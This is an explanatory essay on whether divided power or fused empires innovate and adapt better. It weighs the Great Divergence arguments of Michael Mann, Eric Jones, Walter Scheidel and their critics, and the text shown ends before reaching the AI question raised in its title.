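# Divided Power and Fused Empires: Which Innovates and Adapts Better, and Whether AI Changes the Answer

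## What is being compared when divided power is set against fused empires?

Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, north-western Europe gained a lead in income and power over China and the rest of the world. Historians call this lead, which was most visible after 1750, the Great Divergence. Some explanations for it are political. No single ruler controlled Europe, and most European kings had to share power at home with nobles, towns and clergy, while China had one emperor and one administration for most of this period. According to these explanations, divided power made Europe more inventive and quicker to correct its mistakes than the great empires, which were held back by their unity.

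Modern authors emphasize different forms of divided power. The economic historian Eric Jones stresses Europe's states system, a group of independent states that trade, fight and copy one another over a long period. The historian Walter Scheidel writes of polycentrism, the lasting division of a region among several centres of power, both between states and within them. The sociologist Michael Mann (1986), in *The sources of social power*, emphasizes competition among many holders of power, including but not limited to states.

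The strongest form of the claim applies to societies everywhere, not just in Europe. It is that people produce fewer new techniques and ideas, and bad policies last longer, where one organisation controls the army, the economy, the law and public belief than where several independent bodies hold those powers. On this view, the divided society will win given a few generations and some competition between the two.

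That statement combines several things that can occur separately. A continent may be divided among dozens of states that are all tyrannies. A government may sponsor excellent inventions and still be unable to drop a ruinous policy. An emperor who could behead any minister may have had no way to find out what a distant village grew. A country can get richer for decades by copying foreign machines, but that growth is little evidence that it could have designed them.

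### Four sources of power, and what it means to fuse them

Mann began from the idea that a society consists of several networks of people rather than one structure. These networks form around four means of getting others to do what they otherwise would not, and they seldom share the same boundaries. In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, he traces ideological power to the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Both churches and political creeds have it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature. Mann sharpened his definitions of the other two in a 2012 preface. Military power is the social organisation of concentrated lethal violence, and political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, through law, courts and ministries.

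Most social theorists treat the last two as one, since states own most of the strongest armies. Mann separates them because many armed forces never belonged to a state (feudal levies, knightly orders, the private army of the British East India Company, most guerrillas), and because an army can conquer land beyond the border, where political regulation stops.

The four kinds of power are often in different hands. Medieval western Europe is the standard example. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama, 2021), a review of Scheidel's book on the fall of Rome, describes how kings there kept nominal political power while landed elites acquired the soldiers and economic resources, and the Catholic Church acquired ideological power. In a fused regime, one organisation controls all four, or nearly all. Someone who falls out with that organisation has nowhere else to go for a salary, a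 publisher, a court or a pulpit.

Mann cites the Soviet state as a case where economic and political power fused. He adds that political and military power also fused under the Nazis, Stalin and Mao, because the state killed large numbers of people for who they were and legal procedure was a sham. Fusion is still a matter of degree. Even in what Mann calls an authoritarian state, where all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command, groups with different interests survive. They fight for control of the state because they have no separate base from which to resist it.

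### Rivals outside, separation inside

Fusion describes how power is arranged inside a state, and it varies independently of whether the state has rivals. *The Claim*, the opening chapter of the book *Why Europe?*, describes European rulers as performing a double balancing act, against other rulers abroad and against nobles, clergy and townsmen at home. Crossing internal fusion with external rivalry gives a grid.

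| | Powers inside the state are separate | Powers inside the state are fused |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has rivals of similar strength** | Britain in 1750 | Soviet Union in 1950 |
| **The state has no such rivals** | No clear case | Qing China in 1750 |

Britain in 1750 and the Soviet Union in 1950 each faced a foreign rival, France and the United States respectively. Britain's king governed alongside a parliament, independent courts and a propertied class he could not command, while a single party ran the Soviet army, factories, ministries and press.

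The Qing dynasty fits its cell less neatly. Its placement on rivals is fair for 1750, but an earlier date would be harder to place. The historian Tonio Andrade, whom Koyama cites, points out that China was often divided and at war before the peace that the Qing imposed after 1683. The placement on fusion is rougher. The court claimed authority over everyone and persecuted scholars in what historians call literary inquisitions, but peasants, landlords and merchants ran most of the economy from day to day. Qing China belongs on the fused side, but some distance from the Soviet extreme.

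*The Claim* reports a count by the political scientists Mark Dincecco and Yuhua Wang that illustrates the outside axis. Between 1000 and 1799, the Chinese area held 1.5 states on average and Europe held 85. Many European states were tiny, so the count overstates the number of serious rivals.

The grid shows a problem with the usual evidence. Most writing on the Great Divergence compares Britain with Qing China, which differ on both axes. If Britain did better, the reason may have been its rivals, the separation of powers at home, or the combination. Mann's pair of terms has the same drawback. An empire of domination is a large state that relies on military force and compulsory cooperation, while a multi-power-actor civilization is a shared culture in which several independent holders of power compete and cooperate. The two usually differ on both axes. The Soviet Union is valuable as evidence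 because comparing it with the United States of 1950, which belongs in Britain's cell, varies fusion while both sides have a formidable rival.

The United States after the Soviet collapse is the most likely candidate for the fourth cell, a state with separate powers and no equal. Mann calls the American empire the only global one there has ever been, and no single organisation controlled all four powers at home. But that position is recent, and other rich countries kept competing with American firms and laboratories throughout. The late Roman Republic is another possibility. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, lists Rome among the non-despotic states of the first millennium BC, and it had few equals around the Mediterranean after it beat Carthage and the Greek kingdoms. It became a monarchy little more than a century after it destroyed Carthage. One case proves very little,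 but this one is consistent with the suspicion that separate powers at home do not last long once a state has lost its rivals abroad. With so few cases, the historical record cannot show whether separate powers would keep a society inventive without outside competition.

Both axes, division between states and division within them, date back at least to the eighteenth century. Koyama traces the argument to Montesquieu and David Hume. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu explained European liberty by geography. He argued that Asia's wide plains favoured vast empires, which only despotism could hold together, while Europe's natural barriers favoured middling states that could live under laws. According to *The Claim*, he also argued that the nobility had created the Western tradition of liberty by acting as a counterweight to the monarch. Hume came closer to the question of innovation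 in a 1742 essay on the rise of the arts and sciences. He thought that learning did best among small neighbouring states that traded with each other, because they emulated one another and no authority reached across them all. He contrasted these states with China, a huge empire with one language and one law, where the authority of Confucius spread everywhere and few dared to dispute it.

### What a ruler may decide and what he can carry out

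Qing China and the Soviet Union are in the same column of the grid, but they were powerful in different ways. In the 1984 essay, Mann distinguished two things people mean when they call a state strong. Despotic power is the range of things the ruling elite can do without regularly negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. In his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Mann, Schroeder calls them power over society and power through it.

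In theory, the Chinese emperor owned all of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it. Mann compares such rulers to the Red Queen, who could have anyone at hand beheaded, though people were fairly safe once out of her sight. By contrast, the leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute an opponent, but the tax office can assess and tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

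Mann combined the two dimensions into four types of state, which are different from the four cells above. Feudal states had little of either power. Imperial states, such as Rome or Assyria, had much despotic power and little infrastructural power. Bureaucratic states, his term for today's capitalist democracies, have little despotic power and much infrastructural power. Authoritarian states have a good deal of both, and the nearest examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Mann thought that those two had probably given up some infrastructural reach for despotic freedom, and he noted that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He gives no figures for that, but it is a useful warning against equating concentrated power with effective power.

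Army sizes show how limited an old empire's reach could be. By Koyama's estimates, Qing China around 1700 had some 150 million people and 800,000 soldiers, or 0.5 per cent of the population. England in 1695, while at war, had 5 million people and 100,000 soldiers, or 2 per cent. At the English rate, the Qing would have had 3 million soldiers. Part of the gap may exist because an empire without equals has less reason to arm, so the figures don't show how many more soldiers the court could have raised. However, Koyama cites separate research that finds the Qing state's capacity was declining.

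*States, Ancient and Modern* (Mann, 1977) explains why such states were stretched so thin. Before industrial capitalism, economic ties could not hold a large area together. In the Roman Empire and in China up to 1368, about ninety per cent of people worked the land at or just above subsistence, and many estates and villages supplied most of their own needs. Soldiers and officials had to provide the integration that markets provide now, at great expense. The later Roman Empire used so many of its regional reserves to collect taxes that it weakened its frontier defence.

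This is why evidence about old empires does not transfer directly to modern party-states. If an agrarian empire produced few new techniques, its ruler may have suppressed them, but he may also have lacked the schools, roads or officials to encourage them. In most villages he may have made no difference either way. A party-state with high infrastructural power can close every unlicensed workshop and train a million engineers, neither of which the emperor could do. The old cases might therefore understate or overstate the harm that fusion does today, and we cannot tell which from those cases alone.

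Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, whereas despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. Mann attributes this growth to techniques that no particular group owns, such as writing, coinage, standard weights and fast communications. Mesopotamian officials developed writing to keep temple accounts, and traders and priests later adopted it. In the other direction, the Soviet state used accounting and surveillance methods much like those that capitalist firms had pioneered. The two kinds of power are not always separate. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article on the United States, argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, above all in wartime.

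### When Europe pulled ahead, and by what sort of growth

Scholars disagree about the date of the Great Divergence. The California school, whose historians include R. Bin Wong and Kenneth Pomeranz, holds that the lower Yangtze, the most advanced part of China, was about as developed as Britain until about 1800. In its account, Britain then pulled ahead because it was lucky to have coal close to its industries and colonies that supplied cotton, sugar, timber and silver. On this view, much less of the divergence is due to political structure.

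Mann replied in his 2012 preface that the gap opened between 1660 and 1760. By 1700, he says, England was already producing fifty times as much coal as China. Bad harvests had stopped driving up the English death rate, while in eighteenth-century China grain prices and deaths still rose together. European interest rates had fallen to 3 or 4 per cent by the middle of that century, against 8 to 10 per cent in China. He also cites an estimate by the historian Patrick O'Brien that trade with the New World added only about 1 per cent of GDP a year to British resources. Mann is defending his own thesis, and the coal figure supports it less than the others do, because it shows only that England's luck came earlier. Still, the evidence on famine and credit is hard to reconcile with a sudden break around 1800.

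Even if Europe pulled ahead early, political division cannot explain its lead by itself. Europe had been divided since the fall of Rome, yet Koyama notes that much of western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries afterwards. Those who credit division need to identify an additional cause or explain why the effect took more than a thousand years to appear.

They also need to say what kind of growth they mean. Catch-up growth comes from adopting techniques from elsewhere, and frontier growth from inventing new ones. Europe had a great deal of catch-up growth before it had frontier growth. Mann concedes that his original book neglected the many early modern European techniques that came from China or built on Chinese models. Older economies could also grow for a time by expanding trade and towns, without much adoption or invention. The sociologist Jack Goldstone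 calls such episodes efflorescences, and Koyama uses the term to count Song China and the Islamic Middle East among the societies capable of them. These societies did not reach sustained growth from a continuing flow of inventions.

Growth rates alone do not distinguish invention from borrowing. According to Mann, Britain, then at the technological frontier, grew at about 1 per cent a year at first and never above 3 per cent, even in the mid-nineteenth century. Several countries that industrialised later grew much faster for decades, largely by using borrowed techniques. A fused regime that industrialises late can therefore grow fast and still be bad at invention.

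### Two penalties and their yardsticks

The innovation penalty is the shortfall in new techniques and ideas caused by a regime's concentration of power. The right comparison is with the same society under divided power, with its population, income, schooling and access to foreign knowledge unchanged. Nobody can observe that society, so researchers use stand-ins, such as a similar country under a different regime, or one country before and after its regime changed.

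Some easier measures are misleading. Distance from the world's technical leader misleads because poor countries lag under any constitution. Total output misleads because a large population can hide the harm from fusion. If fusion halved the number of inventions a country of a billion people could produce, that country would still produce ten times as many as an otherwise similar free country of fifty million.

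The adaptation penalty is the delay or failure in correcting mistakes and changing institutions that a regime suffers for the same reason. The natural measure is how long a harmful policy lasts once evidence of the harm exists, compared with how long a similar mistake lasts where power is divided. Speed of decision is a poor substitute because a ruler whom nobody can block may reverse a policy quickly, but he can just as quickly replace it with a worse one, or keep a harmful policy for twenty years because nobody can make him stop.

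A regime can suffer a much larger penalty in invention than in correction, or the reverse. It might fund first-rate rocket engineers but keep a disastrous farm policy for a generation. Neither penalty accounts for the costs of division, chiefly war. A divided society comes out ahead only if its gains in invention and correction exceed those costs.

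## Why did Mann and Jones think a divided Europe outgrew the empires?

Jones published *The European Miracle* in 1981, and Mann published the first volume of his history of power in 1986. Both had to explain why a divided Europe took about a thousand years to become rich. Mann argues that medieval Europeans were already inventive, but so locally that outsiders hardly noticed, and that markets and states took centuries to spread the results. Jones gives more weight to rivalry between kings, which made it dangerous for any king to rob his own subjects.

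### A civilisation with no head

Mann (1986) argues in *European conclusions* that by the mid-twelfth century Europe was a headless federation of villages, manors and small states, in which no authority could give orders to all the others. A peasant might owe labour to a lord, follow the village's rules about the common fields, pay a tithe to the Church and live under a king he never saw.

Mann calls medieval Europe the most agriculturally inventive civilisation since the start of the Iron Age. Its farmers took up the heavy plough, the water mill and the three-field rotation. They had good reason to, because a lord who built a mill or a household that drained a meadow kept much of the proceeds. No distant court had the officials to collect them. Neighbours could also see the result and copy it. Craftsmen in self-governing towns were in a similar position. In Mann's terms, Europe had a lot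 of intensive power, the ability to organise people closely and get great effort from them, but little extensive power, the ability to organise large numbers of people over a wide area.

The evidence for this early lead is weaker than it sounds. In 2012 Mann admitted that he had measured development by the productivity of land when he should have used the productivity of labour. A hectare can yield more grain simply because more people work on it, which leaves nobody better off, and Chinese rice farmers had very high yields per hectare. Mann says the two measures give similar results where both are available, but for most of the period they are not both available.

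Because medieval Europe had no central ruler, a merchant taking wool through three lordships could be robbed in each of them. Empires protected travelers by posting soldiers on the roads. Mann argues that in Europe, Christendom provided much of the same protection through what he calls normative pacification, in which shared norms made strangers peaceful enough to deal with one another. From the late tenth century, for example, church councils proclaimed the Peace of God, which forbade knights to attack the clergy and the unarmed poor. A Genoese trader and a Flemish landowner swore similar oaths and feared the same excommunication, so they could expect each other to keep a bargain even though no king ruled them both. Mann follows the sociologist Émile Durkheim in thinking that common ritual mattered more here than doctrine. Germanic custom and Roman law also helped, but people disputed their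 legal rights, and the Church was the main source of common norms until the Reformation.

It mattered that the Church was fairly weak. Mann thinks that a Christendom with more teeth might have stifled the competition it regulated.

In Mann's account in *The European dynamic* (1986), states harnessed an inventiveness that Europe already had. He dates the first phase of their rise from 1155 to 1477. Kings started out as guarantors of rights and privileges, and gradually came to coordinate some of the main activities in their territories. Lords kept so much autonomy that Mann describes the real constitution as a territorial federalism, held together by personal and dynastic ties. The phase ended with the collapse of the duchy of Burgundy, the last great state of the older feudal kind. States then became what he calls organic, meaning that the state was the central organiser of a ruling class.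 By 1815 capitalism, the organic state and a competitive system of states regulated by diplomacy had carried Europe's old local dynamism across the world.

Mann explains the long delay by arguing that the process took six to eight centuries. Much of it consisted of small steps. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in the 1710s, James Watt began tinkering with it in 1763, and hundreds of designers added improvements over a century and a half. A weakness of the theory is that almost any setback is compatible with a process that long. Mann originally wrote that all the preconditions were in place by the year 800, but he gave this up after reviewers derided it. He now says that conquest from the East or a population crisis could have diverted the process. If the Spanish Armada had succeeded in 1588, England would probably not have led it, and he credits the Armada's defeat more to storms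 than to English seamanship.

Mann also changed his mind about which causes were necessary. In the original volume he singled out Christendom as necessary for everything that followed, and the historian Perry Anderson remarked with some irony that the Catholic Church had turned out to be the hero of the story. In 2012 Mann said this claim was wrong and named two necessary causes. One was intense competition involving all four sources of power, in which villages struggled with manors, lords with towns and guilds, and kings with one another, with their barons and sometimes with the Church. The other was the normative solidarity that kept this competition from becoming a war of all against all.

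In Mann's theory, a divided region also needs a regulator to flourish, and he has not shown why only Christendom could be one. The Islamic world of the eleventh century also had many rulers, and merchants traded across it under a shared religion and legal tradition. Mann concedes that he played down Arab science and trade, and says he would most like to amend the book's neglect of Europe's links with Islam and Asia. That concession does not explain why regulated competition had a different result in the Islamic world.

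### What conquerors contributed

Although Mann favors division, he also sees economic benefits in empire. He writes that empires of domination relied on "compulsory cooperation". An army can force people to work together, and they may then produce more than they would have apart. Conquerors guarded trade routes, built roads and moved techniques from one province to another. His main example is Rome's "legionary economy", in which the legions built much of the empire's infrastructure and their pay and supplies created steady demand. Mann still holds that military power contributed to Roman economic development, though he considers such cases rare.

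Mann also thinks that empires and multi-power-actor civilisations contribute to each other's development. Rulers develop techniques for controlling people, which their subjects then use for their own purposes. Decentralised peoples grow rich and inventive, and conquerors absorb them. Mann's history follows what he calls the leading edge of power, the most advanced civilisation at each date, from the city-states of Mesopotamia to the first empires, then to the Phoenicians and Greeks, to Rome, and finally to medieval Europe. Even Christianity, which regulated divided Europe, had spread along the roads and through the towns of the Roman Empire. On this reading, empires and divided civilisations have each led for a time, most recently divided Europe.

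Mann now says that he neglected how war wiped out many European states. He has come to see this as a kind of imperialism within the continent, in which the larger or better-organised states absorbed the smaller. He told Adereth in *An interview with Michael Mann* that Europe once had about 500 political entities, and that most of the states that have ever existed disappeared, largely because of war. The surviving European states had become very good at concentrated firepower. They used it overseas, first from ships and later on land, where they could defeat Asian armies many times the size of their own.

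### Rival states as a check on plunder

Jones (2003, third edition) discusses the states system only in the sixth chapter of *The European miracle*, after chapters on environment, disasters, technology, overseas discoveries and markets. He thought politics mattered in combination with geography. Europe's fertile districts lay scattered among mountains, forests and marshes. Many could support a state, but none was rich enough to dominate the rest for long. Jones also thought that floods, droughts and earthquakes destroyed more capital in Asia than in Europe. After 1492, Europeans could draw on what he called ghost acreage, land overseas that fed and supplied them.

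The states system added a restraint on rulers. In *The European Miracle, Growth Recurring*, Bentley summarises the argument that early modern European states could not siphon off the wealth of merchants and entrepreneurs, while the imperial states of China, India and the Islamic world could. In Jones's account, European kings often did nothing to promote growth, but they at least refrained from stifling it. They held back partly because they feared exit, the ability of people, money or ideas to leave one ruler's territory for another's. A king who lost taxpayers this way was also more likely to lose wars. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, many Huguenot craftsmen took their skills to England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia, which were his rivals or became so.

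But rivalry can also push rulers to take wealth from their subjects and lenders instead of trying to attract merchants. Philip II of Spain was at war for most of his reign and defaulted on his bankers several times. A king who may lose his throne this year will not worry much about where merchants will settle in ten years. Jones's mechanism therefore needs rulers who expect to survive and subjects who can move away before they are taxed.

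The system also insured Europe against bad decisions, because a king's mistake stopped at his border instead of affecting a whole empire. Spain stagnated for much of the seventeenth century, but the Dutch and the English did not, and Spaniards could later borrow their methods. This protected Europe as a whole but did little for Spaniards who were poor in the meantime.

Jones argued that a common culture gave Europe's small states a share of the bigger market and pool of knowledge that a large empire could offer. Scholars wrote to each other in Latin, ruling families intermarried, and craftsmen found familiar churches and customs abroad, so a technique developed in one country could spread to the others. The shared Christian heritage also sharpened competition, because rulers who had so much in common compared themselves with one another. Mann used Christendom to explain how strangers could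 deal with one another when states were weak, while Jones used it to explain why strong states did not cut the continent into separate pieces.

### Growth without a states system

Seven years later, in *Growth Recurring* (1988), Jones distinguished extensive growth, in which total output rises along with population, from intensive growth, in which output per person rises. (These terms are unrelated to Mann's intensive and extensive power.) He found intensive growth in Song China (960–1279) and Tokugawa Japan (1600–1868), in both cases before Europe industrialised. He concluded, in Bentley's summary, that such growth is a natural development wherever political authorities do not suffocate it. This changed his question to what held growth back in most places. On this view, industrialisation is one form of growth rather than its only cause.

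This revision makes the states system much less important to the explanation. If growth needs only a ruler who leaves people alone, competition between states is one way to get such a ruler, but a unified empire with a frugal or weak court might do as well. Song China and Tokugawa Japan both grew without being part of a European-style system of competing sovereign states, though neither is a pure example of unity. Song China faced powerful enemies to the north, and Tokugawa Japan contained more than 200 domains whose lords ran their own finances.

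The later theory also risks being circular. Rulers everywhere tax, forbid and confiscate, so a historian who knows that growth stopped can always find some official act to blame, and can overlook similar acts where growth continued. To test the theory, historians would need to measure the burden of government before looking at the growth figures, for instance by comparing tax rates and seizures of property in Song China with those in later dynasties.

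### Two different kinds of division

Mann thought the division that mattered was mainly among kinds of power and the many groups that held them, such as monasteries, guilds, barons and kings, while Jones thought it was mainly among states. They mostly describe the same Europe, and each includes some of what the other stresses. Mann counts the system of states among the three networks that spread Europe's dynamism, and Jones has a chapter on markets.

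Jones emphasised competition between states, while Mann put more weight on competition among independent groups within them. Suppose Europe had consisted of twenty states, each with a ruler who controlled the army, the courts, the church and all trade. Jones would expect some of the benefits of division to survive, as long as skilled people could cross the borders. Mann would expect much less, because nobody below the rulers could finance a new venture or refuse an order. Now suppose one king had ruled everything from Lisbon to Cracow, but his towns, barons and bishops had kept their independence. The competition Jones relied on would have gone, but most of what Mann relied on would have remained.

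Europe had both kinds of division, and they supported each other. A town could bargain harder with its king when a neighboring king would welcome its merchants. It is therefore hard to say how much either kind contributed alone, and neither Mann's nor Jones's European evidence can settle the question.

They also disagree about how admirable the process was. Mann distances himself from the notions of European superiority that he finds in Jones and in the historian David Landes. He thinks the process owed more to power than to efficiency, and nothing to virtue. Europeans used lethal force to win monopolies of trade and land, and he thinks people across much of the world would have been better off without the British Empire. Mann argues that the competition Jones valued for restraining rulers also trained those rulers to conquer abroad.

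### Did Europe rise on its own?

The geographer James Blaut thought both men were fundamentally wrong. In *The Colonizer's Model of the World* (Blaut, 1993), he attacked the belief that Europe was more advanced than other regions before 1492 and then modernised through its internal qualities. *Eight Eurocentric Historians* (Blaut, 2000) has a chapter each on Jones and Mann, and lists thirty supposed reasons for European superiority.

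Blaut attributed Europe's rise to colonialism instead. He argued that Europe was not ahead of Asia or Africa before 1492. In his account, Europeans conquered America because they were closer to it, and the precious metals and plantations they gained there let them pull ahead. If he is right, Europe's political division hardly matters. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, reviewing Blaut's *Eight Eurocentric Historians* (2001), called this a pet theory that derived the Enlightenment, modern science and the Industrial Revolution from a single, almost accidental event.

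The distribution of the gains is a problem for Blaut's argument. Spain and Portugal had the first great American empires, and Spain took enormous quantities of silver, yet neither country led the Industrial Revolution. Something besides treasure must have decided which Europeans benefited. The low estimate of Britain's gains from New World trade that Mann uses against the California school also counts against Blaut. Mann agrees with Blaut that Europe achieved global dominance through violence, but he denies that this was a matter of luck. He says that chance often decided which country seized which territory, but that centuries of warfare within Europe had made it more or less inevitable that some European countries would acquire empires. His argument is stronger for Asia than for America, where European diseases killed so many people that conquest is a poor measure of European military skill.

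Blaut's complaint about method is harder to dismiss. He describes much world history as a look back down a tunnel whose walls are the borders of Europe, so a historian who asks why Europe succeeded can find causes only inside Europe. Mann is open to this criticism because his rule was to follow the most advanced civilisation at each date, which around 1100 should arguably have taken him to Song China. Instead he devoted a single comparative chapter to Confucianism, Islam and Hindu caste, and then stayed in Europe from 800 to 1760. Mann admits to a teleological bias, since he reads the Middle Ages with industrial capitalism in view. He defends it by arguing that industrial capitalism was the largest boost to human collective power in history, and he points out that Europeans were conquering the world by the end of his story. These are good reasons to study Europe, but they do not guard against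 calling something a cause because Europe had it, without checking whether other regions had it too.

### Lords, tenants and the English exception

The historian Robert Brenner (2009), another of Blaut's eight, criticises Mann for a different reason in *From theory to history*, where he sees a gap between Mann's theory and his narrative. Mann insists that societies are not systems and that no overall structure constrains the people in them. Brenner replies that we then have no reason to expect their actions to add up to one pattern of development. Yet Mann describes a European dynamic that moved in one direction for centuries, and calls it a single story about a single "society".

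Mann argues that Europe's dynamic looks systematic from a distance, but a closer view shows many separate chains of causes that sometimes met by accident. He also says that economic and military institutions had persistent dynamics of their own, as each generation made small refinements. Calling these dynamics "persistent" comes close to restating what he has to explain. Competition could explain the persistence, since a lord, a town or a king who ignored a rival's improvement would fall behind, but then the theory depends heavily on competition being as strong as Mann supposes.

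Brenner set out his own explanation in a 1976 article on agrarian class structure. In most of medieval Europe, peasants had direct access to land and could feed themselves without selling much. Lords could raise their incomes most easily by taking more from the peasants, so neither side had to improve its methods. England differed because its peasants escaped serfdom but did not gain secure ownership of most of the land. Landlords leased large farms to tenants who competed for them, and a tenant who did not raise his output could lose his farm to someone who would. In France, peasants kept a stronger hold on their plots. East of the Elbe, lords forced many peasants back into serfdom.

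These differences are a serious problem for any theory that relies on Europe's division as a whole. England, France and Poland all belonged to Latin Christendom and had foreign rivals. Polish nobles were more independent of their king than English ones were, and they used that independence to tighten serfdom. Neither a shared religion nor a states system can explain on its own why farming developed so differently in these countries.

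Mann thinks it is insufficient to describe the change as a transition from feudalism to capitalism, because ideological, military and political relations were changing in the same direction. But he cites work by Brenner and Christopher Isett to dispute the claim that China kept pace with England until 1800. Their work shows that English labour productivity rose sharply in the early eighteenth century, so the urban population could double without a decline in the nation's health. The two explanations can be partly combined. Whether lords or peasants won depended on who had soldiers, and on whether the king protected peasants so that he could tax them himself. The division of power inside each country is therefore part of Brenner's explanation, but rivalry among states is still at most a background condition for the changes in English agriculture.

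### Jones and the Asian empires

Critics also say Jones was wrong to portray Asia's empires as poor, stagnant and predatory. They are partly right about China. The Qing court could not reach most villages, so it would have struggled to plunder them, and it may have harmed growth more by providing too little than by taking too much. The contrast between restrained European kings and grasping Asian emperors is too simple if the kings were better at collecting taxes.

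The recent defence of Jones rests on his second book, *Growth Recurring*. *The European Miracle and Beyond* (Magee and Deng, 2025) collects essays in his honour by former students and colleagues. In one of them, *Beyond Eurocentrism and The European Miracle*, Hobson (2025) argues that critics are wrong to call Jones Eurocentric, because *Growth Recurring* deals with early growth in East Asia and is at least as important as the book that made him famous. Hobson's defence is notable because his list of European borrowings from China led Mann to admit a Eurocentric fault of his own.

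Hobson then uses cotton to explain why Britain industrialised when China had long been the technological pioneer. He estimates that Chinese households produced 6 billion yards of cotton cloth in 1750, which Britain did not match until 1900. China had no pressing reason to mechanise, but British manufacturers needed machines because their workers were fewer and less skilled than those in India and China. In 1830 Britain had about 220,000 mill workers, compared with the equivalent of 6 million full-time textile producers in India and 26 million in China, yet its cotton exports had overtaken India's by the 1820s.

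Comparing total cloth output favours China, which had several times as many people in 1750 as Britain had in 1900. The argument about incentives is more interesting, but it gives little support to the 1981 thesis. If scarce and unskilled labour led Britain to mechanise, the states system becomes a secondary cause, although Hobson credits Britain's economic policies with sustaining the growth.

Kent Deng's own essay on Song China also challenges the 1988 thesis. He attributes the boom to a colder climate, which ruined harvests in northern China and forced people to try new techniques, institutions and forms of money. The wealth they created then helped attract the Mongols, who conquered them. In his account, outside accidents both started and ended the growth, which leaves little room for a ruler's restraint as an explanation.

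In another essay, Deng and the economic historian Patrick O'Brien doubt that anyone can yet date the Great Divergence from output figures. Centuries-old Chinese records are patchy, and historians cannot reliably convert them into modern measures of income. Deng and O'Brien calculate wide margins of error for one prominent set of estimates of Qing farming, and conclude that the debate must remain inconclusive.

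## What does Scheidel's case for polycentrism add?

Mann and Jones were mainly interested in what a divided Europe could do. Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), gives more of his attention to why it stayed divided. He thinks historians have spent too long on the fall of Rome, since every empire that did not turn into a nation state has broken up at some point. The odd thing about Europe is that nothing like Rome ever came back. His argument runs as follows:

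1. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's people. No later power ruled more than about 20 per cent.
2. Nothing like Rome could easily have returned.
3. In other regions large empires did return, most reliably in China.
4. Every leading explanation of the Great Divergence depends on Europe's lack of such an empire.
5. That lack was therefore a necessary condition of Europe's later lead and of modern economic growth.

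The contrast with China is real but less sharp than the list suggests. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history and has worked with Scheidel, notes in his review *The Great Escape* (2020) that Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler each united large parts of Europe for a time. China, meanwhile, was often divided. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count that one state ruled China for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911, a little over half.

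### Seven chances to rebuild Rome

Scheidel uses what he calls minimal rewrites of history to judge whether an outcome was likely. He changes one small, plausible thing, such as a battle or a death, and asks whether the result would have been different. The outcome was fragile if one small change would have altered it, and robust if it would have taken many large changes.

He applies this test first to Rome's rise. Alexander the Great might have stopped it by marching west in the late fourth century BC. Scheidel finds few later chances to stop it, because Rome could field far more men than its rivals. Koyama estimates that the Republic had 160,000 soldiers in 225 BC out of 3 million people, or 5.3 per cent, when farming societies normally managed less than 1 per cent. Rome also won control of the whole Mediterranean coast at a time when few other states could contest it, and no later European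 power had both advantages.

Scheidel then examines seven occasions, from the sixth century to the early nineteenth, when someone might have built another empire like Rome's. The East Roman emperor Justinian retook Italy and North Africa, but plague and new invasions followed almost at once, and he lacked the Roman Republic's manpower. Arab armies conquered Spain in the eighth century, but by 756 Spain had a ruler independent of the caliph. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the Frankish empire in 843. The German emperors of the tenth to thirteenth centuries exhausted themselves fighting popes, princes and Italian towns.

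The Mongols, who reached Poland and Hungary in 1241, could beat European armies in open battle. But they had hundreds of thousands of horses and too little grassland to feed them, according to a review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. They would also have had to take Europe's stone castles and walled towns one at a time, because Europe had no central government that could surrender for the rest. The last two occasions are the bids by the Habsburgs and Ottomans in the sixteenth century and by France from Louis XIV to Napoleon. By then, other powers were forming alliances against anyone who seemed likely to win.

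The Habsburg emperor Charles V came closer than anyone else since Rome to ruling Europe. He was Holy Roman Emperor from 1519 to 1556 and also held Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy. He had conquered little of this territory. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that he owed it to generations of successful marriages and dynastic luck, and that he ruled his kingdoms as separate entities. He also fought the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, France in Italy and Protestant princes in Germany.

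Charles V inflicted a crushing defeat on France and later beat the Protestant princes, but neither victory lasted. His army captured King Francis I at Pavia in 1525, and Charles held him in Madrid. Francis signed a treaty giving up Burgundy, repudiated it once he was home, and made an alliance with the Ottoman sultan in 1536. Charles defeated the Protestant princes in 1547, but five years later a new league of princes with French support forced him to flee from Innsbruck.

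Changing the succession would not have made a lasting empire much more likely either. When he abdicated, Charles divided his lands between his son Philip and his brother Ferdinand. If Philip had received everything, he would have inherited the same enemies and a collection of kingdoms with no common treasury. Philip also married Mary I of England, and a child of theirs would have inherited England and the Low Countries. But under the marriage treaty, Spain would still have gone to Philip's older son, so the likely result was another middling state. A lasting empire would have required large changes to history, since France, the Ottomans and the Reformation would all have had to be weaker at once, and Charles would also have needed a way to tax all his subjects.

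Scheidel argues convincingly that each of the seven attempts was unlikely to succeed, but the chance that at least one would succeed could still have been substantial. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success was about 30 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it was slightly more than half. Each attempt must have had a very small chance of success if Europe's division was as secure as Scheidel believes. Such chances are hard to estimate from narrative, which is part of why Turchin thinks historians should attempt counterfactuals only with explicit mathematical models.

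### How tax, arms and religion came apart

The lack of a common treasury went back to the end of Roman rule. In the first centuries AD, Rome and Han China had been growing more alike. Both used taxes to pay for professional officials and standing armies. Both empires then collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the late sixth century, while western Europe went on dividing. Scheidel calls this split the First Great Divergence and centres it on the sixth century. The better-known divergence, in income and power, came more than a thousand years later, and he thinks it depended on the first.

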